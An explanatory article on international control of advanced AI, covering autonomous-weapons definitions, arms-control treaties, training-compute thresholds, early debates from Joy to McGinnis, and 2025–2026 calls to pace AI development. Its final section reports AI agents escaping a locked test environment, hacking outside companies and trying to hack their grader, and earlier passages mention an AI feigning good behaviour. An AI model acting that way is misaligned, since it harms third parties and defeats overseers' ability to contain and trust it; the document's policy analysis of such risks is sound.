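# International control of advanced AI and the proposal to treat autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction

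## Autonomous weapons, weapons of mass destruction and how arms treaties work

International control of advanced AI means agreement between governments to limit what states, companies and armed groups may build or do with artificial intelligence. Some proposals would restrict weapons that choose and attack people without a human decision on each attack, and a few experts want governments to treat such weapons like nuclear, chemical and biological arms. Others would restrict advanced AI itself, meaning the most capable general systems and their expected successors, up to superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks).

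Neither effort has produced a treaty. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two more years without settling whether the rules they write will be binding. No international agreement caps the size of the general AI systems developers may train. People who want either kind of limit usually model it on twentieth-century arms treaties, so this section starts with what those treaties say and how they work.

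### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Diplomats call these "lethal autonomous weapons systems". According to a report on the Geneva talks by Anews, a Turkish news channel, the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. Because the definition is based on function, the weapon need not look like a robot or use AI. Since the 1970s, warships have carried radar-guided guns, such as the American Phalanx, that track incoming missiles and fire at them according to criteria the crew has set beforehand, because a sailor could not react in time. Some definitions are broad enough to include land mines.

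In September 2026 government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, agreed on a common description of autonomous weapons. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek press report, it covers one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention. The description is not binding, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that states had diluted it in the last hours. It still includes the capacity to select a target without human intervention, which Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a legal commentary on the June draft, had called the "definitional core" of such a weapon.

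That core separates autonomous weapons from several things that people confuse with them. *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, a report on the November conference by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, gives the example of a remotely piloted drone. The drone may fly to its destination automatically, but a human operator watches the camera feed, picks the target and decides to fire. AI that only helps the drone navigate doesn't make it an autonomous weapon, because the operator still makes the decision to attack.

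Software that only suggests targets also falls outside the definition, because it applies no force itself. Militaries call it a decision-support system. It sifts sensor data and intelligence and recommends what to strike, and a person then orders an attack with a separate weapon. Many people worry about how carefully that person checks the recommendation.

Automatic terminal guidance is harder to classify. The operator marks a target in the video, such as a truck, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, which helps when jamming has cut the radio link. In this case, a person has chosen the target. If the crew instead sends the drone to strike any truck it detects in a valley, the software selects the target, although the last seconds of flight may look identical.

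The chair of the expert group addressed this boundary hours before the group adopted its report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the chair distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, from a category of targets within which the system works out what to attack. Giving the system a category does not take it outside the definition. The chair added that the test is what a weapon is capable of, and that the group had not adopted proposals to define these weapons by their purpose or primary function. This test is awkward to apply to a drone that has one mode for following a marked truck and another for searching. The drone has the capability whichever mode the crew uses, although a crew that marks one truck has plainly chosen the target itself.

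The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator supervises it and can halt it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit such weapons.

### The two rules of war in dispute

Autonomous weapons already fall under international humanitarian law, the law of war, and most of the argument about them concerns two of its rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.

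Both rules depend on circumstances that change. A fighter who drops a rifle and surrenders becomes protected at that moment, and recognising the surrender may require understanding a gesture. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes another case in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon launched while the bus was a lawful target might strike after it had stopped being one. Proportionality also requires a forecast, and a commander who does not know where or when the strike will happen has little basis for estimating who will be nearby.

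The ICRC can hardly envisage a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of legal violations. It is much less worried about their use against missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, which are military objects by nature. Defenders of the technology start from the same observation. The ethicist Nathan Wood has argued that some systems can reliably distinguish military targets from protected people and objects, and would sometimes be legally and morally better than the alternatives. So present law does not ban all autonomous weapons. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the target, the place and the time, and the flat ban the ICRC wants on autonomous attacks against people would be a new rule.

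### Weapons of mass destruction

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is older than the atomic bomb. The Archbishop of Canterbury used it in 1937 with the bombing of Guernica in mind, which was carried out with ordinary explosives and incendiaries. The UN defined the phrase more narrowly in August 1948. Its Commission for Conventional Armaments had to specify which weapons were outside its remit, because a separate commission already dealt with atomic energy. The definition covered atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical weapons, lethal biological weapons, and any weapons developed later with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other weapons listed.

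"Conventional" weapons are therefore all the others, such as rifles, artillery, mines, tanks, and aircraft with high-explosive bombs. A conventional attack can kill more people than an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. American incendiary bombs, which are conventional, killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night of March 1945. Sarin is a weapon of mass destruction, but the sarin that a sect released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed fewer than twenty. National usage of "weapon of mass destruction" can be looser. American prosecutors applied the term to the pressure-cooker bombs used at the 2013 Boston Marathon.

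The 1948 clause on future weapons is the way to add autonomous weapons to the list of weapons of mass destruction, whatever legal effect that would have. The clause is based on destructive effect, whereas the Geneva description of an autonomous weapon refers only to function. A robot with one rifle that picks its own targets fits the Geneva description but is nowhere near as destructive as an atomic bomb. An argument for adding autonomous weapons to the list therefore has to show that some of them, used in some quantity, could destroy on a comparable scale, and it would apply only to those weapons.

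### Four kinds of arms control

Governments can intervene at different stages of a weapon's life. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts arms control agreements into four kinds by the stage they target.

- **Denying access to a technology.** The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tries to keep the means of making a bomb away from states that have none.
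- **Banning a weapon.** The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile them, though the underlying technology is open to all.
- **Limiting numbers.** The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let five naval powers keep their battleships and capped the total tonnage.
- **Restricting use.** The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed chemical and biological weapons in war and left states free to keep stockpiles.

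Whether a treaty bans using a weapon or stockpiling it affects how violations can be detected. Other armies and journalists may see evidence of forbidden use on a battlefield, but finding a forbidden stockpile requires someone to inspect the depot.

States refuse limits on weapons far more often than they accept them. CNAS says the main reason is military value, which governments weigh against how horrible or destabilising a weapon seems. Most states have given up chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon can replace them. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held well, partly because it is narrow and still allows armies to use lasers that dazzle temporarily. This record suggests that a ban on a weapon that proves decisive in battle is unlikely to succeed, even if many people find the weapon repugnant.

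### The steps from a category to enforcement

Whatever its kind, a regime needs five working parts.

An arms treaty needs a category, which says what the rule covers, and an obligation, which says what parties must do or refrain from doing. Simple categories have worked best in the past. "No gas", for example, leaves an army little room to gradually stretch the rule. Parties must also be able to meet the obligation in combat. In the early twentieth century, states agreed to restrain submarines and the bombing of cities, then found in wartime that the limits did not fit the way crews used submarines and aircraft, and abandoned them.

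The next step is adoption by a group of states that includes the weapon's producers. A ban that the producers ignore achieves little, even if most of the world ratifies it. Verification means finding out whether a party keeps its obligations, through declarations, inspections or technical means. Governments are wary of it because the openness that reassures a rival may also reveal where their own forces are weak. Sometimes ordinary intelligence-gathering is enough and the treaty needs no inspectors.

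Enforcement, the response to a breach, can take the form of sanctions or force, but CNAS considers fear of reprisal the most important means of enforcement during a war. In the First World War, Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet without a treaty after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with it.

Four existing treaties supply most of the comparisons.

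The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-armed states, which undertake to pursue disarmament, and bans every other party from having nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses accounting and inspections to check that those other parties do not divert nuclear material to bombs.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its parties from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile purposes. It has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

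The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons and requires parties to destroy any they have. An organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to military sites and to civilian chemical plants.

The CCW is a framework treaty to which its parties add protocols on particular weapons. So far, the protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision, and the treaty has no inspection or enforcement system of its own.

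### Training compute, and two objects of control

A limit on general AI needs something to count, as a naval treaty counts tons. The usual candidate is training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. For a language model, engineers estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in its training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out the corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

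The same total can also be calculated from the hardware. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The measure appeals to regulators in large part because of this link to chips and electricity, which are physical things. Language models also tend to improve in a fairly regular way as training compute grows, and a developer can work out the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

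Training compute is a rough measure of an AI system's ability. As algorithms and data improve, developers can achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so they can build increasingly capable systems that stay below a fixed regulatory threshold. The measure also excludes the computing that a finished model uses when it works through a problem at length.

The amount of compute used in training gives almost no indication of whether a weapon is autonomous. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the present wave of AI research in 2012, took fewer than 10¹⁸ operations to train, less than a ten-millionth of the European threshold. A missile-defence gun needs no trained model. A state could observe a strict cap on training compute and still field thousands of drones that select their own targets.

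A rule on autonomous weapons binds armed forces, whereas a rule on AI development would mostly bind companies in peacetime. To check compliance with a weapons rule, inspectors would have to examine weapons, their software and the records of attacks, while inspectors of AI development would go to data centres. CNAS thought a ban on every military application of AI was probably infeasible because the technology has both civilian and military uses, and saw more hope in rules against specific uses. Limits on advanced AI cannot target specific uses so easily, because their advocates object to what a general system might become able to do, whoever owns it and whatever it is for. The limits therefore have to restrict building such a system.

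## The first calls to give up or regulate advanced AI, and the argument that a ban would fail

The idea that people should stop building some kinds of advanced AI reached a wide public in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine printed Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy was an unlikely person to call for limits on technology, since he had co-founded Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist, and had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He wanted scientists to hold back from the most dangerous work in three fields: genetic engineering, robotics (in which he included artificial intelligence) and nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines atom by atom. Over the next fifteen years other writers proposed regulators and a treaty instead, and in 2010 the law professor John McGinnis argued that a ban could not work.

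### Why Joy thought the new technologies worse than nuclear weapons

Joy had already made the argument in October 1999, in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In the printed text, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, he explained that governments had one great advantage in controlling nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because making them often took large-scale activity, such as processing uranium, or rare knowledge and facilities. He expected the powerful technologies of the new century to be compact and portable enough for a small group to use. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, quotes the essay's phrase for the result, "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Ideas are harder to control than the refined uranium or plutonium a bomb-maker needs, because anyone can copy them.

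Self-replication made this worse. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered virus, or a robot that can build more robots, could keep spreading after its maker had lost control of it, much as influenza does, Joy told Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*. Joy worried less about a film villain who intended harm than about an ordinary business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody had foreseen. He also expected defenders to lose, because an attacker needs only one virus to get through.

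Joy thought AI could be dangerous even if nobody misused it. He expected the computers of 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and thought that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be a small step to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* doubted that a robotic world was possible within a lifetime, citing AI's relative failure up to then.

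In an interview for Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), Joy gave seven reasons why these technologies would be harder to regulate than nuclear technology. They advance very fast. Self-replication gives one person's act wide effects, and nobody can recall what has escaped. They are commercial rather than military, and will create great wealth. A personal computer may be enough to design something dangerous. The technologies blur the line between machines and living things, and nobody can predict in detail what they will lead to. Joy mainly feared individuals. He said that managing many companies with disastrous technologies in their laboratories would be difficult but conceivable, whereas giving the same power to every person in the world was unacceptable. Most later demands for limits on advanced AI concern large developers, which worried him less.

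### What relinquishment meant

Joy's remedy, which he called relinquishment, was to hold back technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This goes further than most arms control because it would stop some research before anyone had built anything dangerous. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, leaves the science open.

He nevertheless saw that convention as a hopeful precedent and suggested a verification regime like the one for biological weapons. He also pointed to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have met since 1957 to discuss arms control, though he thought they had started about fifteen years too late. And he wanted scientists and engineers to take a kind of Hippocratic oath.

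The biological precedent gave Joy little help with verification, where he most needed it. Negotiators began work in the 1990s on a protocol to add the inspections that the convention lacks, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Biotechnology firms, worried about their trade secrets, had helped to weaken the planned inspections, and American officials then doubted that the weakened inspections would work. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle* pointed out that nearly all offensive and defensive research on biological weapons is identical, so a laboratory can present weapons work as defence. Charles Piller, who wrote the article, still saw some merit in stopping a technology before it exists, since arms control usually means dismantling what states have already built. He thought this might be possible for nanotechnology, whose main applications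 were unproven, but robotics and genetic engineering seemed to him already too entrenched in research and commerce.

Joy was vague about how relinquishment would work. Castillo's *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects* reports that he stopped short of proposing a governing body when he spoke at Harvard in May 2000. He told Salon that something had to be restricted, whether people's actions, the information or the tools. He suggested secret patents but added that they might make things worse. His later suggestions were more concrete. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT require insurance for risky research* reports that he wanted businesses doing risky research to insure against catastrophes, and guilds of scientists to have the power to limit access to dangerous ideas.

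Other technologists answered Joy within months. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More called Joy's thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, thought the developments were inevitable. In *Promise + Peril* (2000), he asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment.

### Four proposals for regulation

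James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, accepted Joy's fears but disagreed with giving up the technologies. Hughes (2007) argued in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that a complete ban had never been politically feasible for technologies that also have peaceful uses. States would also need to research the banned technologies to defend themselves against anyone who broke the ban. Giving them up could also lead to more deaths, since work on engineered germs helps against natural epidemics. Over several decades, he thought, giving up the technologies might prove more dangerous than developing them.

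Hughes wanted transnational agencies with the power to verify and enforce rules on genetic, molecular and information technologies. His nearest model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has to allow nuclear power while discouraging nuclear weapons. A state that failed to apply the rules would face "compelling sanctions". He was frank about the obstacles. The UN had not been able to make Iraq, Iran and North Korea cooperate with inspectors, and the United States and Russia had never agreed to "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their own nuclear facilities. (He overstated one case, writing that the United States withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. It rejected the inspection protocol and remained a party.)

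*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of ways to reduce the danger from AI at or above the human level, describes a proposal by the American judge Richard Posner that one country could adopt alone. He wanted a law that would send research projects in dangerous fields to a federal board, which would forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. Roman Yampolskiy and a co-author later suggested boards for AI similar to those that review medical and social research at universities, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. Such a board can judge a particular project instead of a whole field, but a project it forbids can move abroad. Posner thought that dedicated efforts on AI could wait while people gathered more information.

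Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, called for international regulation to ensure that advanced AI systems value the long-term well-being of people. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that he did not go into much detail. The missing detail is important because inspectors enforcing his rule would have to find out what a machine values, which is harder than counting missiles. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AI with the wrong goals might pretend to behave correctly. Hibbard also favoured open-source development.

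Grant Wilson of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute drafted what Sotala and Yampolskiy call possibly the most detailed proposal up to then. *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (Wilson, 2013) recommended a binding treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. It based the treaty on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a grave danger before scientists are certain of it. A body of experts would decide whether a line of research gave rise to a "reasonable level of concern". If so, every party would have to regulate the research, or even prohibit it temporarily. The treaty would also provide for laboratory safeguards, rules for scientists, public participation and oversight of scientific publications.

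Wilson used the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the planet, to show why outside experts are needed. He concluded that courts handle such unlikely but enormous harms badly, and that scientists who assess the risks of their own project may have a conflict of interest. In an article for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, he and Seth Baum considered making the UN Environment Programme responsible for AI. But AI seemed to fall outside its mandate, and they thought a new international body might be the best option.

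With a trigger based on expert concern, the treaty's drafters don't have to define dangerous AI in advance, and the experts can change their minds as the field changes. But whether the treaty restricts AI then depends on who the experts are. Wilson himself thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate risk and that AI would become dangerous later. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported that mainstream academics did not consider advanced AI a serious threat. If the treaty had been in force in 2013, its experts might well have left AI alone.

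### McGinnis's argument against a ban

In *Accelerating AI*, an essay for Northwestern University's law review, McGinnis (2010) addressed the fear that people would lose control of "strong AI", his term for machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving, and the fear that computer-driven weapons would make war more destructive. He thought both fears were overblown, but his case against a ban does not depend on that judgement.

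1. Computing is essential to military power, and states compete for military power. The United States had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007.
2. If the United States gave up AI alone, hostile states would have more reason to develop it, so a ban would have to be global.
3. A global ban would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament. Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it is to persuade such states, and international institutions could not verify even a nuclear ban.
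4. AI is much harder to verify. A nuclear bomb needs a few known technologies and substantial infrastructure, whereas many routes may lead to strong AI and the research "can be done in a garage".
5. AI has lucrative civilian uses, so companies and scientists would keep working on it, and a government would struggle to enforce the ban even on its own residents.

A ban would therefore restrain only those who chose to obey it, and would give an advantage to what McGinnis called "the worst nations on earth". He rejected Joy's oath on similar grounds. Many scientists would refuse it because they did not share Joy's forecast. Governments would not let the others honour it, and private industry would pay them to break it. Even a scientist who meant to comply could not predict which discoveries would advance AI.

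McGinnis wanted the American government to fund "friendly AI", AI that will not use its autonomy to endanger people. He thought officials knew too little to write clear requirements for it, or even to set the terms of a prize, so he proposed research grants like those of the US National Institutes of Health. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards, starting with a small budget. He argued that if friendly AI kept a head start in computing power, it could help people find ways to prevent the dangers from other kinds of AI.

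### What McGinnis wrote about battlefield robots

McGinnis also opposed a ban on battlefield robots, but he never discussed whether to class them as weapons of mass destruction. His essay uses that phrase once, for chemical and biological weapons. He thought robots would make conventional forces less vulnerable to those weapons and so make the weapons somewhat less effective, which he considered a benefit.

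He expected other benefits too. Armies use lethal force partly to protect their own soldiers, so a country risking only robots would be more likely to use stun guns and other non-lethal weapons. The proportionality rule might also become stricter, since protecting a machine justifies less force than protecting a soldier. In the long run, robots might distinguish civilians from combatants better than other weapons do. Robotic weapons would also favour technologically advanced countries, above all the United States, which he considered a good enforcer of peaceful conduct. That advantage would give countries without it a reason to ask for a ban.

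His main example was the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft whose crew decided when to fire, so its record is poor evidence about weapons that select their own targets. The garage argument is also weaker against a weapons treaty than against a ban on AI research, because a state that wants autonomous weapons in large numbers has to manufacture them, train troops with them and use them in war.

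### How well the premises hold

Armies clearly need computing, and states have usually refused to give up weapons they found useful. But McGinnis needed a stronger claim, that a state would lose its military edge by giving up strong AI. He weakened that claim when he argued that the United States could develop robotic weapons and friendly AI together, because computer-driven weaponry need not lead to AI that displaces humanity. If he was right, a treaty could ban AI that displaces humanity and still let armies keep most of their robots.

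Strong AI might give a state a military advantage, but only if the state can control it. The dispute over whether states would cooperate depends on whether leaders believe they can. Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2009 that AI could be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual. The economist James Miller, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy also discuss, feared instead that a government falling behind in the race might think it worthwhile to start a nuclear war before it lost.

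The commercial value of AI is a good argument against banning all of it, as Hughes had said, but a weaker one against a narrower rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows a large civilian industry to operate under inspection. AI is harder to define, however. In work that the survey cites, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt pointed out that attempts to draw a clear line between narrow and general AI had failed.

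McGinnis also judged the nuclear treaties by their worst cases. Persuasion failed with Iran and North Korea, but many states that could have built nuclear weapons have not done so. Whether a similar record would be good enough for AI depends on how much harm one cheater could do. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought a single uncooperative nation might be enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case a ban on advanced AI would have to work much better than the nuclear treaties have.

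Later AI training put in doubt the premise that advanced AI could be built in a garage. The premise was reasonable in 2010, and even two years later Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program, on two consumer graphics cards. But a training run at the European Union's threshold would occupy ten thousand data-centre chips for about a month, which is far more hardware than anyone has in a garage.

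Some writers had doubted the premise before training reached this scale. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied to McGinnis that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which outsiders might detect without elaborate surveillance. According to *Regulation and AI Risk*, by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer argued in 2015 that governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in AI research, which could make it open to regulation. But large training runs may still be hard to find, and part of the premise still holds. Some work on better algorithms needs little equipment, and anyone who obtains a finished model's file can copy it, as Joy feared people would copy dangerous ideas.

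McGinnis saw no value in a ban that some states would break. Hughes's partial answer was that codes of ethics and self-regulation, though inadequate in the end, could provide "crucial time" to write global rules before the technologies spread, especially if the leading countries also restricted exports. Goertzel and Pitt suspected that governments would regulate only after an "AGI Sputnik", a startling achievement that made human-level AI seem possible to everyone, and that such AI might then arrive before negotiators could finish a treaty.

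How much time partial compliance gains depends on who complies and how far ahead they are. Suppose the careful developers are three years ahead of the careless ones and pause for two. The world gains two years, and the careful developers still build advanced AI first. If their lead is only one year, the same pause gains the world one year, and the careless developers build it first. Kaushal and Nolan made this objection in 2015, writing that regulation would give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt it. McGinnis's conclusion is therefore strong if the race is close, but much weaker if the leaders are far ahead or can withhold something their rivals need.

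McGinnis's own remedy, grants for friendly AI, also depends on a lead, because he was counting on the friendly systems to stay ahead of the rest and help contain them. Grants do not stop anyone from building unfriendly AI, and Sotala and Yampolskiy stress that making only some advanced AI systems safe is not enough. McGinnis also thought an AI's indifference to people would be much easier to cure than malevolence, because programmers could make it weigh human values. Sotala and Yampolskiy were far less confident. They cited work arguing that nobody has found a satisfactory formal statement of human values, and that an AI with most of those values could still produce an unacceptable world if it lacked one of them.

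Governments can also fund safety research while they regulate. The survey treats review boards and public grants as two ways to make safety research advance faster than capability research. Sotala and Yampolskiy generally favoured regulation, mainly because they considered an AI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, though they did not know which kind of regulation would work best.

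## What governments are now asked to do about advanced AI, and what they have agreed

Bill Joy based his case against advanced AI on forecasts, and as late as 2013 few academics took the danger seriously. By 2026 the people asking governments for limits included the chief executive of one leading AI company and more than a thousand employees of several such companies. Governments have responded with talks, plans for an alert channel and voluntary commitments, none of which requires anyone to slow down.

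*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, traces such appeals back to March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but it did not commit them to any particular measure.

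### Four calls for limits

More than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They include former heads of state and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*. A month later the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which has since gathered 71,390 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the early signatories.

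Both calls of 2026 followed an accident. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

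| Call | Addressee | Request | Start or end | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | All governments | An international agreement on things AI must never do or be used for | Agreement by the end of 2026 | Audits and an independent body |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody by name | A ban on developing superintelligence | Ends once scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | Not stated |
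| Pacing the Frontier | The US government | Support for international work on the means to slow AI down | A slowdown only if it becomes necessary | Tools that someone still has to develop |
| We Must Pace the Frontier | AI companies, then democratic governments, then their rivals too | Slower improvement of AI models | Now, with no end date | Outside evaluators working inside the companies |

The Red Lines signatories propose a single list of limits on weapons and AI development. According to Particle News's summary, the list includes bans on lethal autonomous weapons, AI control of nuclear systems, mass surveillance, undisclosed impersonation of people and AI that copies itself. No single audit could check compliance with all of these bans. The signatories consider voluntary promises by companies insufficient and want a legally binding accord. At the start of December 2026, no such accord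 existed.

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a stricter ban but leaves more of the details open. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public clearly supported going ahead. The statement does not specify who would certify either condition. Public support can at least be measured, and the organisers' own polling, which thezvi cites, found 64 per cent in favour of the ban and 5 per cent in favour of carrying on as now. Scientific agreement would be harder to establish, because researchers would have to use evidence from weaker systems to judge the safety of one nobody had built. It therefore matters how strong those weaker systems may become, but the statement sets no limit. Some of its supporters' allies have tried to supply the missing details. Scher, Abecassis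 and colleagues (2025), for example, propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training.

The employees made a smaller request, for tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories want the US government to back an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). "Automated" refers to AI that carries out AI research, which the companies believe they may be close to achieving. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi). Willison (2026) found 1,324 names on it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

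Axios uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, to explain why people who could slow down on their own ask a government for help. Suppose two companies would both rather go slowly together than race. Each would lose customers and researchers if it slowed alone, and could gain by pressing on if the other slowed. So they race, though neither wants to. A promise to slow down would probably not last unless each company could check that the other was keeping it, which makes the letter's modest request a sensible first step. Someone would still have to decide when a slowdown had become necessary.

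### What Amodei means by pacing

Amodei went further than the employees for two reasons. He thinks AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the July break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

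He proposes that companies keep training models rather than pause, but take longer to make each one safe and have outsiders confirm that they have done so. He thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

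The plan begins with "embedded evaluators", people from an independent organisation who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because bank supervisors have legal authority and a company can ask evaluators it invited in to leave. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

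Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of "unchecked" progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rival firms from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He proposes using evaluators to verify any pacing commitment, but it is hard to imagine either the United States or China letting the other's evaluators work in its best laboratories.

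Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said "Dario is right", but he seems to have meant something different. According to Outlook India, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a product would not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a law on the most advanced AI should contain at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Under such a law, Anthropic could no longer dismiss its evaluators. He still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Some people who fear AI more than he does think this is inconsistent. *On Dario's Second Pacing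 the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, which leads other companies to race as well, and that even the good example is far from adequate. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

### Talks at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, both limited to non-military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who are to summarise research on AI's risks and benefits every year, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. It may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a series of meetings for governments, companies and other groups, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026. It has no mandate to write a treaty. Neither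 body binds any government or company, so Particle News overstated their powers when it presented them as a way to steer negotiations on enforceable limits.

The panel could still help with one problem in the Statement on Superintelligence, which is deciding whether a scientific consensus exists. A standing group of scientists from many countries could plausibly judge that. The US government will give the panel's findings less weight than other governments will, because the United States voted against appointing its members.

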